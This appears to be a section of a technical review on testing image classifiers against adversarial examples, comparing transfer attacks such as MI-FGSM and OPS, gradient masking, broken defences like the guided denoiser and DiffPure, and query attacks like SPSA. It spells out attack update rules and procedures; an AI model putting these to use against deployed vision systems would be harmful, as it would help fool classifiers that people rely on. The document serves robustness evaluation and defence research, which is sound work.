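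The first-order formula shows how gradient lengths affect a mixed pool. Suppose the gradients of a standard and a robust surrogate are perpendicular and equally long, and the target's gradient aligns with only one of them. An attack along their sum keeps $1/\sqrt2$, or 71%, of the cosine that the matching surrogate alone would have given. Losing 29% is reasonable when the tester doesn't know which kind of target it is. But robust networks tend to have much smaller gradients. If the standard surrogate's gradient is ten times as long, the sum points almost entirely in its direction, and an attack on a robust target keeps only 10% of the matched cosine. Simply adding the losses may therefore make a mixed pool behave like a standard one, at least in the first steps of the attack. Rescaling each gradient to the same length before adding them avoids this.

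## How much does it depend on the attack method and the effort spent?

Changing only the attack, with the same surrogate and budget, can move a transfer score by 80 percentage points. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026; a different team from the Wang and colleagues of the previous section) ran dozens of attacks on the same standard ResNet-50 and tried the resulting images on other classifiers. A basic iterated attack fooled an undefended Swin transformer on 15.7% of images, and the strongest attack fooled it on 96.3%. A tester who ran only the basic attack would report a robust accuracy of 84.3% for a classifier that the strongest attack reduces to 3.7%.

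### One step, many steps and momentum

Most transfer attacks are elaborations of three short update rules. The one-step attack from the first section is the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). With $\hat g(x)$ again standing for the surrogate's gradient, now at the image $x$, its rule is:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\hat g(x)).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each colour value, so a value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. If the loss were a linear function of the image, no other change within an ℓ∞ budget would raise it more. Real losses are not linear, and at a budget of 16/255 the gradient at the original image poorly predicts the loss once the colour values have moved by 16 levels.

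The iterated form, I-FGSM, divides the budget into $T$ steps:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\hat g(x_t))\big),\qquad \alpha=\epsilon/T.$$

Here Π keeps every value within the budget. This is PGD without its random starting point.

The momentum form, MI-FGSM, steps in the direction of a running total of past gradients:

$$m_{t+1}=\mu\,m_t+\frac{\hat g(x_t)}{\lVert\hat g(x_t)\rVert_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(m_{t+1})\big).$$

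The number μ sets how much weight the attack gives to gradients from earlier steps. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) lists the usual settings as a maximum perturbation of 16/255, ten steps of 1.6/255, and μ = 1, which keeps the earlier gradients at full weight.

Suppose the scaled gradient for one colour value is +3, −1, +2 and −1 over four steps. I-FGSM moves the value up, down, up and down, leaving it where it started. MI-FGSM uses momentum, so it follows the running totals, which are 3, 2, 4 and 3. Because these stay positive, it moves the value up at all four steps despite the brief reversals in the gradient.

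### Fooling the surrogate and missing the target

Wang, Ge and colleagues used the same settings on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. They attacked three convolutional networks and four transformers, all undefended, and also tested five defences. They counted any wrong label as a success, so a few successes may be images the target would have got wrong anyway. The last column is the plain average over the seven undefended targets.

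| Attack, built on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Seven targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 28.5% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 19.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 34.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% | 53.5% | 54.6% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% | 70.9% | 71.7% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 86.7% |
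| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 96.5% |

Increasing the attack from one gradient step to ten doubles its success rate on the surrogate but lowers it on every other undefended network. Wang, Ge and colleagues call this overfitting because it resembles a model memorising its training data. The first gradient points towards weaknesses that other networks partly share, while later steps move towards peaks in the loss that only the surrogate has.

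The step size may also contribute. With steps of ε/T, a colour value reaches the limit of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign at all ten steps. FGSM moves nearly every value by the full 16, while I-FGSM moves many of them by less.

The surrogate column doesn't help in choosing between the better attacks. All six iterated attacks score between 97.5% and 99.9% on the surrogate. GRA has the lowest score of the six, but it fools Swin more than four times as often as I-FGSM does.

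The stronger attacks are designed to depend less on the peculiarities of the surrogate. VMI-FGSM samples gradients at random points around the current image and uses their average to correct the gradient at the image itself. GRA also averages gradients over nearby points, and it takes smaller steps on colour values whose gradient keeps changing sign. MEF looks for images where the surrogate's loss stays high even at the nearby point where it is lowest, since a small difference between two networks is then less likely to make the attack fail. OPS applies random transformations and perturbations while computing gradients, so the attack has to work against many altered versions of the surrogate at once.

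The 6.2% average in the previous section came from PGD images built on a standard ResNet-50 at the same budget. OPS averaged 96.5%, which suggests that the earlier figure was low in large part because of PGD rather than the surrogate, although the two experiments used different targets.

### Better method or more computation?

Newer attacks are sometimes weaker than older ones. AdaMSI-FGM, published in 2024, averages 37.7% over the seven undefended targets, well below the 54.6% of VMI-FGSM from 2021. AI-FGTM, another successor to MI-FGSM, does worse than MI-FGSM itself. Wang, Ge and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, in which researchers leave strong older attacks out of their tables or compare an image-transforming attack only with attacks that don't transform the image. A tester who picks a recent attack because of the results in its own paper can therefore end up with a weak test.

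Their benchmark also has a fairness problem, which they partly acknowledge, because ten steps can require very different amounts of computation. I-FGSM computes ten gradients per image, while an attack that averages 20 gradients at each step computes 200. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025), the extra gradients greatly improved all four attacks compared, including GRA and VMI-FGSM, as the number of samples per step rose to 15, and GRA continued to improve beyond that. The attack in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) made most of its gains on undefended targets by 13 samples and seven steps, and improved slightly afterwards.

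Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, built the TA-Bench benchmark to separate the benefit of an attack's idea from the benefit of extra computation. They examined variance tuning, the method behind VMI-FGSM, which computes 20 gradients on noisy copies of the image at each step, and compared it with a baseline that simply averaged the same number of gradients, computed with the same kind of noise. The baseline was slightly stronger. The same happened with two other published attacks, and Li and colleagues concluded that the benefit probably came from the averaging and the altered inputs, not from the mechanisms the attacks' inventors had credited.

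TA-Bench's main result suggests that the choice of method is not mainly a choice of how much to compute. Li and colleagues took 5,000 images that all their target networks classified correctly, limited perturbations to 8/255 and ran every attack for 100 steps. When they used I-FGSM on a ResNet-50 to create the perturbations, the nine other networks still had an average accuracy of 87.79%. Adding random noise to the image, dropping random patches of the perturbation, resizing and shifting the image, and using a form of momentum together lowered that accuracy to 35.70%. The 52-point drop did not come from averaging many gradients, because they made only one altered copy per step. I-FGSM did not lack steps either, since it had ten times the usual number.

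Combining more alterations does not always make the attack stronger. When Li and colleagues added rescaling to the combination, the average accuracy over all ten surrogates rose from 42.42% to 43.12%. Mixing in another image as well raised it to 44.11%. They suspect that the altered images no longer looked enough like normal inputs.

The choice of base attack can also make an idea look better than it is. When Li and colleagues built NAA, which attacks the surrogate's internal features, on I-FGSM, it lowered the average accuracy from 91.58% to 72.65%. When they built it on the strong combination, the average accuracy was 42.60%, so the attack was no more effective than the combination alone.

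### How long to run the attack

Suya and colleagues tested the effect of effort directly in 2023. They used four surrogates together, a budget of 16/255 and 100 ImageNet images that every target classified correctly. They ran targeted attacks for 40 steps, which they treated as the conventional length, and then for longer. Against a DenseNet-201, the success rate of MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with random resizing, rose from below 20% at 40 steps to nearly 80% with enough steps. The longer run still took less time than 40 steps of Admix-FGSM, a more elaborate attack.

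A test that stopped at 40 steps would have needlessly missed about 60 of the 100 images, because the extra steps ran on the attacker's own computer without querying the target. SMIMI-FGSM, a stronger attack, gained less, going from about 75% to about 85%.

Comparing attacks by number of steps also distorted their ranking. After 100 steps, MIDI-FGSM looked slightly worse than SMI-FGSM, an attack that smooths the gradient over neighbouring parts of the image. But MIDI-FGSM ran almost twice as fast, and it did better when Suya and colleagues gave both attacks 30 minutes per batch of five images. They argue that testers should compare attacks at equal running time, and they argue similarly about query attacks.

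An attacker with no access to the target has to decide when to stop without measuring success on it. Success on the surrogates is a poor guide, because in these experiments it reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target was still low and rising. An image that barely fools the surrogates has little margin for the differences between them and the target, and further steps widen that margin.

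The surrogates' loss is not a reliable guide to when to stop an attack either. Suya and colleagues ran an untargeted SMIMI-FGSM attack against an adversarially trained Inception-v3. Success on the target peaked after about ten steps and then declined, although the loss on the surrogates kept rising until the end of the run. Waiting for the loss to level off would have produced a weaker attack than stopping early, and so made the target look more robust. They found no local signal that identifies the best time to stop.

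Later work also finds that more steps strengthen some attacks but not others. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses 200 steps at a budget of 4/255 for attacks without momentum, because the conventional ten would underestimate many of them. It keeps ten steps for momentum attacks, which get worse with more. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes a targeted attack on six commercial AI models that accept images and text. The attack's average success rate rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, fell to 82.5% at 400 and was 84.5% at 500.

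This makes the low success rates in RobustBlack, the benchmark of defended classifiers from the previous section, harder to interpret. Djilani and colleagues left most attack settings at the software libraries' defaults, including ten steps. Some of the attacks without momentum might have done better with more steps, but the decline that Suya and colleagues saw against a robust target is a reason to doubt that longer runs would have helped all of them.

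### Budget and goal

The perturbation budget affects how well a test separates good attacks from bad ones. With four surrogates and a budget of 16/255, almost every attack that Suya and colleagues tried fooled undefended targets nearly 100% of the time, so a careless choice of attack would have gone unnoticed. At 8/255, some success rates dropped below 60%, and the ranking of the attacks changed. Against an adversarially trained target at 16/255, the best and worst attacks were about 30 percentage points apart. A poor attack inflates a target's robustness score most when the target is hard to fool, whether because of the classifier or the budget.

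Changing the goal has an even larger effect. For the targeted part of their benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues allowed 300 steps instead of ten. These are the success rates for four attacks, again built on the ResNet-50:

| Attack | Swin, any wrong label | Swin, chosen label | ViT, any wrong label | ViT, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 96.3% | 24.8% | 90.6% | 13.0% |
| L2T | 86.4% | 84.3% | 63.2% | 41.5% |
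| BSR | 84.7% | 29.2% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| DeCoWA | 75.6% | 31.5% | 59.8% | 7.2% |

OPS is the best of the four attacks at causing any error but the worst at causing a chosen error in Swin. L2T, which learns a suitable combination of image transformations during the attack, is by far the best at causing a chosen error, the goal of a targeted attack. Wang, Ge and colleagues write that attacks designed for targeted goals generally do better at them, but L2T beats all four of the specialised transformation attacks they tested, even though it was not designed for targeted goals.

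When a targeted attack fails, the classifier may still have mislabeled the image. Under the targeted OPS attack, Swin did not give the chosen label to 75.2% of images, but it gave an unknown number of those some other wrong label. Treating 75.2% as robust accuracy would greatly overstate Swin's robustness, since its accuracy under the untargeted version of the attack is 3.7%.

Every targeted success is also an error, so the targeted success rate is a lower bound on the share of images that can be misclassified. On Visformer, another of the transformers, L2T produced the chosen label on 93.6% of images after 300 steps, but its untargeted version caused errors on only 88.0% after ten. The untargeted test therefore missed possible errors on at least 5.6% of the images, even though it had the easier goal.

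### A setting that helps one surrogate and hurts another

Many transfer attacks shrink the image slightly by a random amount at each step and pad it back to full size at a random position. This technique, called "input diversity", is meant to stop the attack from overfitting, and several attack methods include it by default. Jiang and Chen (2026) found in *The Scissors Effect* that its effect depends on the surrogate. They added it to MI-FGSM and attacked four undefended ImageNet classifiers at 16/255. With a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate, average success rose from 44.0% to 58.6%. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it fell from 76.0% to 65.7%, with a drop on all four targets.

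They then took a series of ResNet-50s that differed only in the budget used for adversarial training, and attacked a standard Swin-B with 500 images:

| Surrogate's training budget | Without resizing | With resizing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 41.2% | 54.2% | +13.0 points |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | 82.9% | −5.5 |
| 1/255 | 86.0% | 79.1% | −6.9 |
| 2/255 | 78.4% | 65.9% | −12.5 |
| 4/255 | 62.2% | 51.3% | −10.9 |
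| 8/255 | 44.4% | 37.8% | −6.6 |

Even the lightest adversarial training reverses the effect on this target. The table also shows that slightly robust models are much better surrogates for an undefended target than highly robust ones. A tester who chose the model trained at 8/255 and left resizing on would measure 37.8%, less than half the figure for the model trained at 0.5/255 with resizing off.

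Jiang and Chen explain the reversal by noting that averaging the gradient over resized copies of an image can reduce noise but also distorts the gradient's direction. A standard surrogate's gradient changes direction when the image changes by as little as 1/255, and averaging removes some of that noise. An adversarially trained surrogate's gradient is already steady, so averaging distorts it without making it less noisy. When they averaged over 20 resized copies, the variance of the attack direction fell to about 6% of its original value for the standard ResNet-50 and rose by 38% for the robust one. Resizing pulled the average direction away from the original gradient by about the same amount in both cases.

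Jiang and Chen's explanation fits most of their models but not the one trained at 8/255. That model's gradient is as noisy as a standard network's, so resizing should have helped, but it made the result 6.6 points worse. They call the explanation a candidate, which seems right.

They also conclude that leaving resizing on with a robust surrogate makes the target look more robust than it is. The evidence is strong for undefended ImageNet classifiers but much weaker for defended targets, where a tester would have most reason to use a robust surrogate. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, resizing lowered the success of attacks from a robust surrogate by 6.8 points against an undefended network but caused no measurable drop against an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-100, where the targets were all robust, the effect almost disappeared at the default setting.

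Which surrogate works better also depends on the budget. At 16/255, the robust surrogate without resizing beats the standard surrogate with resizing, 76.0% to 58.6%, but at 4/255 the standard one does better, 47.1% to 34.9%. This supports the suspicion from the previous section that much of robust surrogates' success against undefended targets comes from large budgets.

Naming the attack and its surrogate may not be enough to determine the result. Jiang and Chen ran MI-FGSM from the same robust ResNet-50 against the same Swin-B in two popular software libraries. The success rate was 68.6% in one and 42.2% in the other, because the libraries differ in their default number of steps, step size and image preparation. That 26-point gap is twice the 13 points lost to resizing on this target. The name "ResNet-50" is also ambiguous, because the torchvision library offers older and newer weights for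 it. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend the newer ones, which were trained with stronger data augmentation and are somewhat more robust.

Smaller details of the test can instead make classifiers look slightly less robust than they are. Many researchers feed adversarial images straight into the target, skipping the resizing and cropping it would normally apply. When Li and colleagues restored those steps, average accuracy under I-FGSM rose from 86.16% to 87.79%. Some researchers also test images with fractional colour values, which an ordinary image file cannot store. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend saving each image as a normal file before showing it to the target.

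## Which defences looked robust only because the test was weak?

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues re-tested four published defences that classified between 15% and 75% of images correctly under the kind of attack their designers had used. Stronger attacks within the same budget reduced the accuracy of all four to 10% or less. An adversarially trained network, included for comparison, did not show a similar drop.

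| Defence | Dataset and budget | Accuracy, original kind of attack | Accuracy, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | 10% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | 1% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | 51% |

The first accuracy column comes from their own reruns under standard conditions, so it differs slightly from what the designers published.

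### Attacks that left out the defence

Saving a photograph as a JPEG discards fine detail, and Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017 that it would also discard adversarial changes. They built adversarial images on the classifier without compression, then compressed the images before classifying them. Against strong adversarial images, the system with compression got 15% right and the plain classifier got none. A tester can't run PGD on the whole system, because JPEG rounds its numbers and so has no useful gradient. Uesato and colleagues instead estimated a gradient from the system's outputs on slightly altered images, and this attack reduced the system's accuracy to zero. They note that anyone can remove a classifier's gradient without removing any adversarial examples, for instance by having it report only its top label.

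PixelDefend assumes that adversarial images are improbable. It uses a generative model to estimate an image's probability, then adjusts the pixels to raise it. The strongest attack in the original test was FGSM, the one-step attack, computed on the undefended network. The designers had also tried to attack the whole system, but the gradient vanished as it passed back through the long series of adjustments. The gradient-free attack avoided that problem and cut accuracy from 75% to 10%. Uesato and colleagues used a faster version of PixelDefend, so the two figures are not exactly comparable.

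The same theory fails for detection. A detector based on the generative model caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD images while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones. When the attacker also optimised the images for high probability under the model, the detector caught none of them and scored them as more natural than the originals.

The high-level guided denoiser won the defence track of a 2017 contest at the NIPS machine learning conference. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) observed that an ordinary denoiser removes much of the adversarial noise, but the remainder grows from layer to layer until the classifier gives a wrong label. They therefore trained their denoiser to make the classifier's internal responses to the cleaned image match its responses to the original photograph.

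The "white-box" test of the denoiser used images built on undefended networks, with attacks that also generated the denoiser's training images. The black-box test used a different surrogate, but its attack was weak. At a perturbation size of 4/255, it lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy only from 76.7% to 61.2%, so a high score for the defended classifier was weak evidence of robustness.

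The denoiser is a neural network with ordinary gradients, so Uesato and colleagues treated it and the classifier as a single network and ran PGD on it, which reduced accuracy from 75% to zero. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) got the same result at 4/255 and could produce any label they chose on every image. They also reduced accuracy to zero against Pixel Deflection, a defence that swaps random pixels for nearby ones and then smooths the image.

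These tests look severe because the surrogate shared every weight with the classifier inside the target. To see what was missing, write the defended system as $m(t(x))$, where $t$ is the defence and $m$ the classifier, and write $g$ for the gradient of the classifier's loss. When $t$ has a derivative, the gradient of the whole system's loss is

$$J_t(x)^{\top}\,g(t(x)),$$

where $J_t$ describes how each value coming out of the defence responds to each value going in. An attack on the undefended classifier uses $g(x)$ instead. It ignores how the defence changes the perturbation, and it computes the gradient at an image the classifier will never see.

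Suppose a defence replaces each pair of neighbouring pixel values with their average. An attack designed against the undefended classifier might raise one value by 2 and lower its neighbour by 2. The average stays the same, so the classifier receives the same input as it would for the clean image, and the tester records a success for the defence. An attacker who accounts for the averaging would raise both values by 2, and the averaging would leave that change intact. The first test therefore shows only that the defence removes perturbations designed without it in mind.

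Random resizing failed for a different reason. Xie and colleagues resized and padded each image by random amounts so that an attacker could not predict what the classifier would receive. Their strongest attack accounted for the defence by averaging over 21 fixed patterns of resizing and padding, so the resulting image could overfit to those patterns. Uesato and colleagues drew a new random pattern at every step of the attack, and accuracy fell from 36% to 1%.

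### The control case

Adversarial training is a useful comparison because it adds no component that a test could leave out. The adversarially trained network was 47% accurate under PGD and 51% accurate under the gradient-free attack, which had cut PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to 10%. Only 0.2% of all images withstood PGD but not the gradient-free attack, so accuracy under both attacks combined is about 46.8%. Uesato and colleagues call this far from conclusive, since both attacks could have missed the same adversarial examples, but the two attacks search in very different ways and their results largely matched.

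The contrast appears in transfer tests too. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues tested the guided denoiser and an adversarially trained network with adversarial images made on the same standard ResNet-50 at 16/255. Under the basic iterated attack, the denoiser looked much more robust, failing on 5.9% of images compared with 39.7% for the adversarially trained network. Under GRA, one of the stronger attacks, the adversarially trained network did better, failing on 49.7% compared with 73.6% for the denoiser.

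### Gradient masking

*Gradient masking* means that a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for it in nine defences that were accepted at ICLR 2018, another leading conference, and presented as robust to white-box attack. Seven relied on it. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely, leaving between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh partially, leaving 55%.

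"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" identified three causes of this apparent robustness and developed a remedy for each. Some defences, like JPEG compression, have no usable derivative. For these, the attacker runs the image $x$ through the real defence $t$ but computes the gradient as if $t$ had left the image unchanged. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The flawed transfer tests used $g(x)$, the classifier's gradient at the original image, so the remedy can be as simple as using $g(t(x))$, its gradient at the processed image. Each BPDA step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little as long as the defence changes images only slightly.

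Other defences are random, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. The third group runs a long optimisation that makes gradients vanish or explode, so the attacker searches only among images that the optimisation would leave unchanged. PixelDefend's accuracy under attack fell to 9% in this study, close to the 10% that Uesato and colleagues measured with a different attack.

Designers of these defences had claimed white-box robustness, so access to the weights had not guaranteed a strong test. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that an attack has run into masked gradients:

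- One-step attacks do better than iterated ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The list of five signs of gradient obfuscation came with a warning that it might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that other researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the five signs cannot establish whether a defence is sound.

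*Adaptive attacks*, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, became the expected standard after 2018, but some defences still looked robust only because they were tested poorly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), a second large re-evaluation led by Tramèr, defeated 13 defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks.

### A defence that claimed only black-box robustness

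Athalye and colleagues left out ensemble adversarial training because its designers argued only for black-box security. It grew out of a striking case of gradient masking. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined an Inception-v3 network that Kurakin and Goodfellow had earlier helped to train on one-step adversarial images. These are its error rates at a budget of 16/256:

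| Attack | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0% |
| One step along the network's own gradient | 26.6% |
| One step, transferred from a standard Inception-v4 | 36.3% |
| Two steps along the network's own gradient | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 64.8% |

The network appears to resist the one-step attack it was trained on, but the same attack causes more errors when it is computed on an unrelated network. A random step followed by one gradient step is even more effective than two gradient steps, so the first gradient step helps the attack less than a random one. Training had bent the loss sharply around each image, so the gradient there pointed in a poor direction and, in effect, the network learned to make its own training attacks weak. Small gradients are not the cause, since the network's gradients are larger on average than those of a standard Inception-v3.

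The remedy was to train partly on adversarial images made by attacking other, fixed networks, whose gradients the new network could not distort. The best result was an Inception-ResNet with 20.2% error on clean images and 27.0% under the worst of 20 transfer attacks. But those attacks were basic. They were made on standard networks, and the strongest was FGSM, because iterated attacks without momentum transferred poorly.

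In a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues report that the best later transfer attack, by Wu and colleagues, left the network with 22% accuracy at nearly the same budget. The original test had therefore overestimated robustness by roughly 51 percentage points, though the two experiments differed. The later attack needed no access to the network's weights, so a stronger threat model does not explain the gap. The defence still helps against transfer attacks, according to the note, but adversarial training with multi-step attacks has superseded it.

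### The 2017 contest

The NIPS contest should have been a good remedy for weak self-testing, since independent teams supplied the attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a final round with 107 defences, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted ones. The organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 secret images, with perturbation budgets between 4/255 and 16/255. Attackers could not query the defences and had about five seconds of computation per image.

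The guided denoiser won with a score of 95.3%, but that score is an average over all the attacks. Many of them were weak, and the targeted ones were much weaker than the rest. Kurakin and colleagues also computed each defence's accuracy under its single worst attack:

| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided denoiser | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing with ensemble adversarial training | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
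| Random perturbation with ensemble adversarial training | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Ensemble adversarial training alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The contest's own data therefore show that the winner's robust accuracy was at most 11.8%. The defence with the best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, came 24th. Even 53.6% overstates that defence's robustness, because it is the accuracy under the one attack that did the most damage across all the images, rather than under the most damaging attack for each image.

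The last row also shows that a defence can weaken once its model is public. The same network led the first development round with 95.3%, ahead of 69 other entries. Its designers then released it, which let other teams build attacks directly on its weights. Attacks also improved throughout the contest, so the release probably explains only part of the fall.

Attacks continued to improve after the contest. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) reports a 73.0% average success rate against the top three defences and three baseline networks, compared with 66.4% for the contest's winning attack. These averages are not purely black-box results, because the winning attack's surrogates included all three baseline networks and the new attack built on the same configuration. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*,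 Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) reasoned that defended networks rely on different parts of an image from standard ones, so an attack should not depend on the exact position of each feature. They blurred the surrogate's gradient before each step, which approximates attacking many slightly shifted copies of the image at once.

They used no defended networks as surrogates and built their images on four standard ones together, at 16/255. The last column combines the blur with momentum and random resizing:

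| Defence | FGSM | MI-FGSM | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided denoiser | 4.9% | 38.6% | 82.6% |
| Random resizing | 13.8% | 32.8% | 81.4% |
| Ensemble adversarial training (Inception-ResNet) | 13.4% | 32.8% | 78.0% |
| JPEG compression | 38.1% | 67.7% | 83.4% |

FGSM makes the guided denoiser look much better than the other three defences. Under the combined attack, all four perform almost equally, and none works well. Three of the four people who ran this experiment had helped design the guided denoiser.

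### Diffusion purification

DiffPure, the diffusion purifier from the first section, is harder to test than any defence in the contest. The re-evaluations described in that section lowered its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.64% to between 42% and 47%, whereas the guided denoiser's accuracy had fallen to zero.

Evaluators of diffusion purifiers faced all three causes of masked gradients in some form. A purifier passes the image through a network many times, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. Storing those passes takes too much memory, and each run uses fresh noise. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives these as the reasons why AutoAttack, normally a dependable package, fails on diffusion purifiers. BPDA also fails. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that blurring and JPEG compression barely alter a clean image, so an attacker can get a good gradient by treating them as no change at all. A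 diffusion purifier alters even clean images considerably, which makes that approximation inaccurate.

According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), most researchers who designed earlier purifiers considered BPDA the strongest adaptive attack available. The DiffPure evaluation was stronger because it used gradients computed through the full purification process. But this method depended on the accuracy of a numerical solver, and nobody had compared different attacks that used the full gradient.

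The defence also turned out to be exposed to attackers without the weights. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, tried 23 transfer attacks on ImageNet defences at 16/255. These are error rates for DiffPure and for one of their adversarially trained networks:

| Attack | DiffPure | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 22.2% |
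| PGD on a standard ResNet-50 | 13.1% | 22.1% |
| CDA, a network trained to generate perturbations | 62.0% | 26.0% |
| RFA, using an adversarially trained surrogate | 69.4% | 62.0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that DiffPure gives a false sense of security, and they suggest that its random noise cannot remove the smoother, more structured changes that CDA and RFA make. The CDA result supports this well, but the RFA result is less specific to DiffPure, since RFA did almost as much damage to the adversarially trained network. The full-gradient attacks refuted the original white-box claim, but these figures do not, because the attack budget of 16/255 is twice that of the CIFAR-10 tests.

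Another purifier in the same experiments, NRP, shows why testing a defence against a single strong attack is not enough. It failed on only 3.9% of images under CDA but on 78.9% under plain PGD. Its designers had trained it on fairly smooth perturbations, which it removed very well.

More recent work also found diffusion purification hard to test, and did not settle how robust it is. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes two attacks. The first used a neural network as a stand-in for the purifier and failed, probably because the stand-in could not reproduce the purifier's random variation. The second succeeded against a weaker purifier with only nine diffusion steps, lowering estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1% after 100 PGD steps. It took two days on two data-centre processors. A tester with less computing time might well have stopped after the first attack and reported that the defence was robust.

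### Is it fair to assume that the attacker does not know?

The designers of some of these defences reply that they never claimed to resist an attacker who knew about the defence. In a footnote to the guided denoiser paper, Liao and colleagues concede that their white-box attacks "should be called oblivious attacks", meaning that the attacker is unaware of any defence. They also argue that black-box robustness is the more useful goal because real attackers seldom have the model's weights. The contest report, which they co-wrote, says that denoising fails against white-box attackers who know about it but can work against black-box ones. Uesato and colleagues accept part of this and credit both the guided denoiser and ensemble adversarial training with real progress against black-box attacks.

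Athalye and Carlini reject the reply. In earlier work, Carlini had helped define the oblivious attacker as an extremely weak opponent, though one that could still defeat some defences. Many older defences already withstood this attacker, and any serious attacker would consider that there might be a defence. They add that a black-box attacker may know which defence is in use and lack only its exact parameters.

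Their argument is the stronger one for a deployed classifier. Few defences are popular, so an attacker who suspects a denoiser can train one, or attack several likely defences together. The footnote is also hard to reconcile with the same paper's abstract, which says that the denoiser makes a classifier more robust to "either white-box or black-box adversarial attacks". That claim is much broader than the test could support.

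The reply fails even for the attacker that the footnote describes, who uses no knowledge of the defences. Dong and colleagues built their images on standard networks without such knowledge, and they still fooled the guided denoiser on 82.6% of images. The reply could not be used for random resizing, because its designers had tested an attacker who knew about the defence.

It is fair to assume that attackers do not know the defence when they must commit to an image before it exists or have no way to learn of it. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) mainly concerns such a situation. People perturb their pictures before publishing them to stop image generators from editing them, and cannot know what someone else will later use to clean them. The paper also tests its purifier on ordinary image classification. It runs AutoAttack without computing gradients through the purifier and reports that both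 DiffPure and the new method "substantially restore robustness". For a classifier that always has a purifier in front of it, this repeats the test that the guided denoiser passed in 2017.

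## What do query attacks add, and when do they mislead too?

A query attack tests a purifier and its classifier together, even if the tester doesn't know about the purifier, because each trial image goes through the complete system. It also needs no surrogate, which removes the main source of error in transfer tests. But it can still overestimate robustness if its search for adversarial images is poor or too short, or if the defence works by corrupting the outputs that guide the search.

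### Searching with answers alone

Most query attacks try to lower the *margin*, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. Once the margin is negative, the target mislabels the image. A tester without the weights can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how the margin changes, but doing this one colour value at a time would take more than 150,000 queries per step on an ordinary ImageNet input.

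*Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation* (SPSA), which James Spall published in 1992, nudges all the values at once. It is the gradient-free method that Uesato and colleagues used to break PixelDefend and JPEG compression. Each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Draw a random pattern $v$ that gives every colour value either +1 or −1.
2. Query the target twice, with the image shifted by a small amount δ along the pattern and then by the same amount against it.
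3. Divide the difference between the two margins by 2δ and multiply the result by the pattern.
4. Repeat with $n$ patterns and average the results.
5. Move the image in the direction that lowers the margin, and bring it back within the budget.

With $f$ for the margin, the estimated gradient is

$$\hat g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f(x+\delta v_i)-f(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\,v_i.$$

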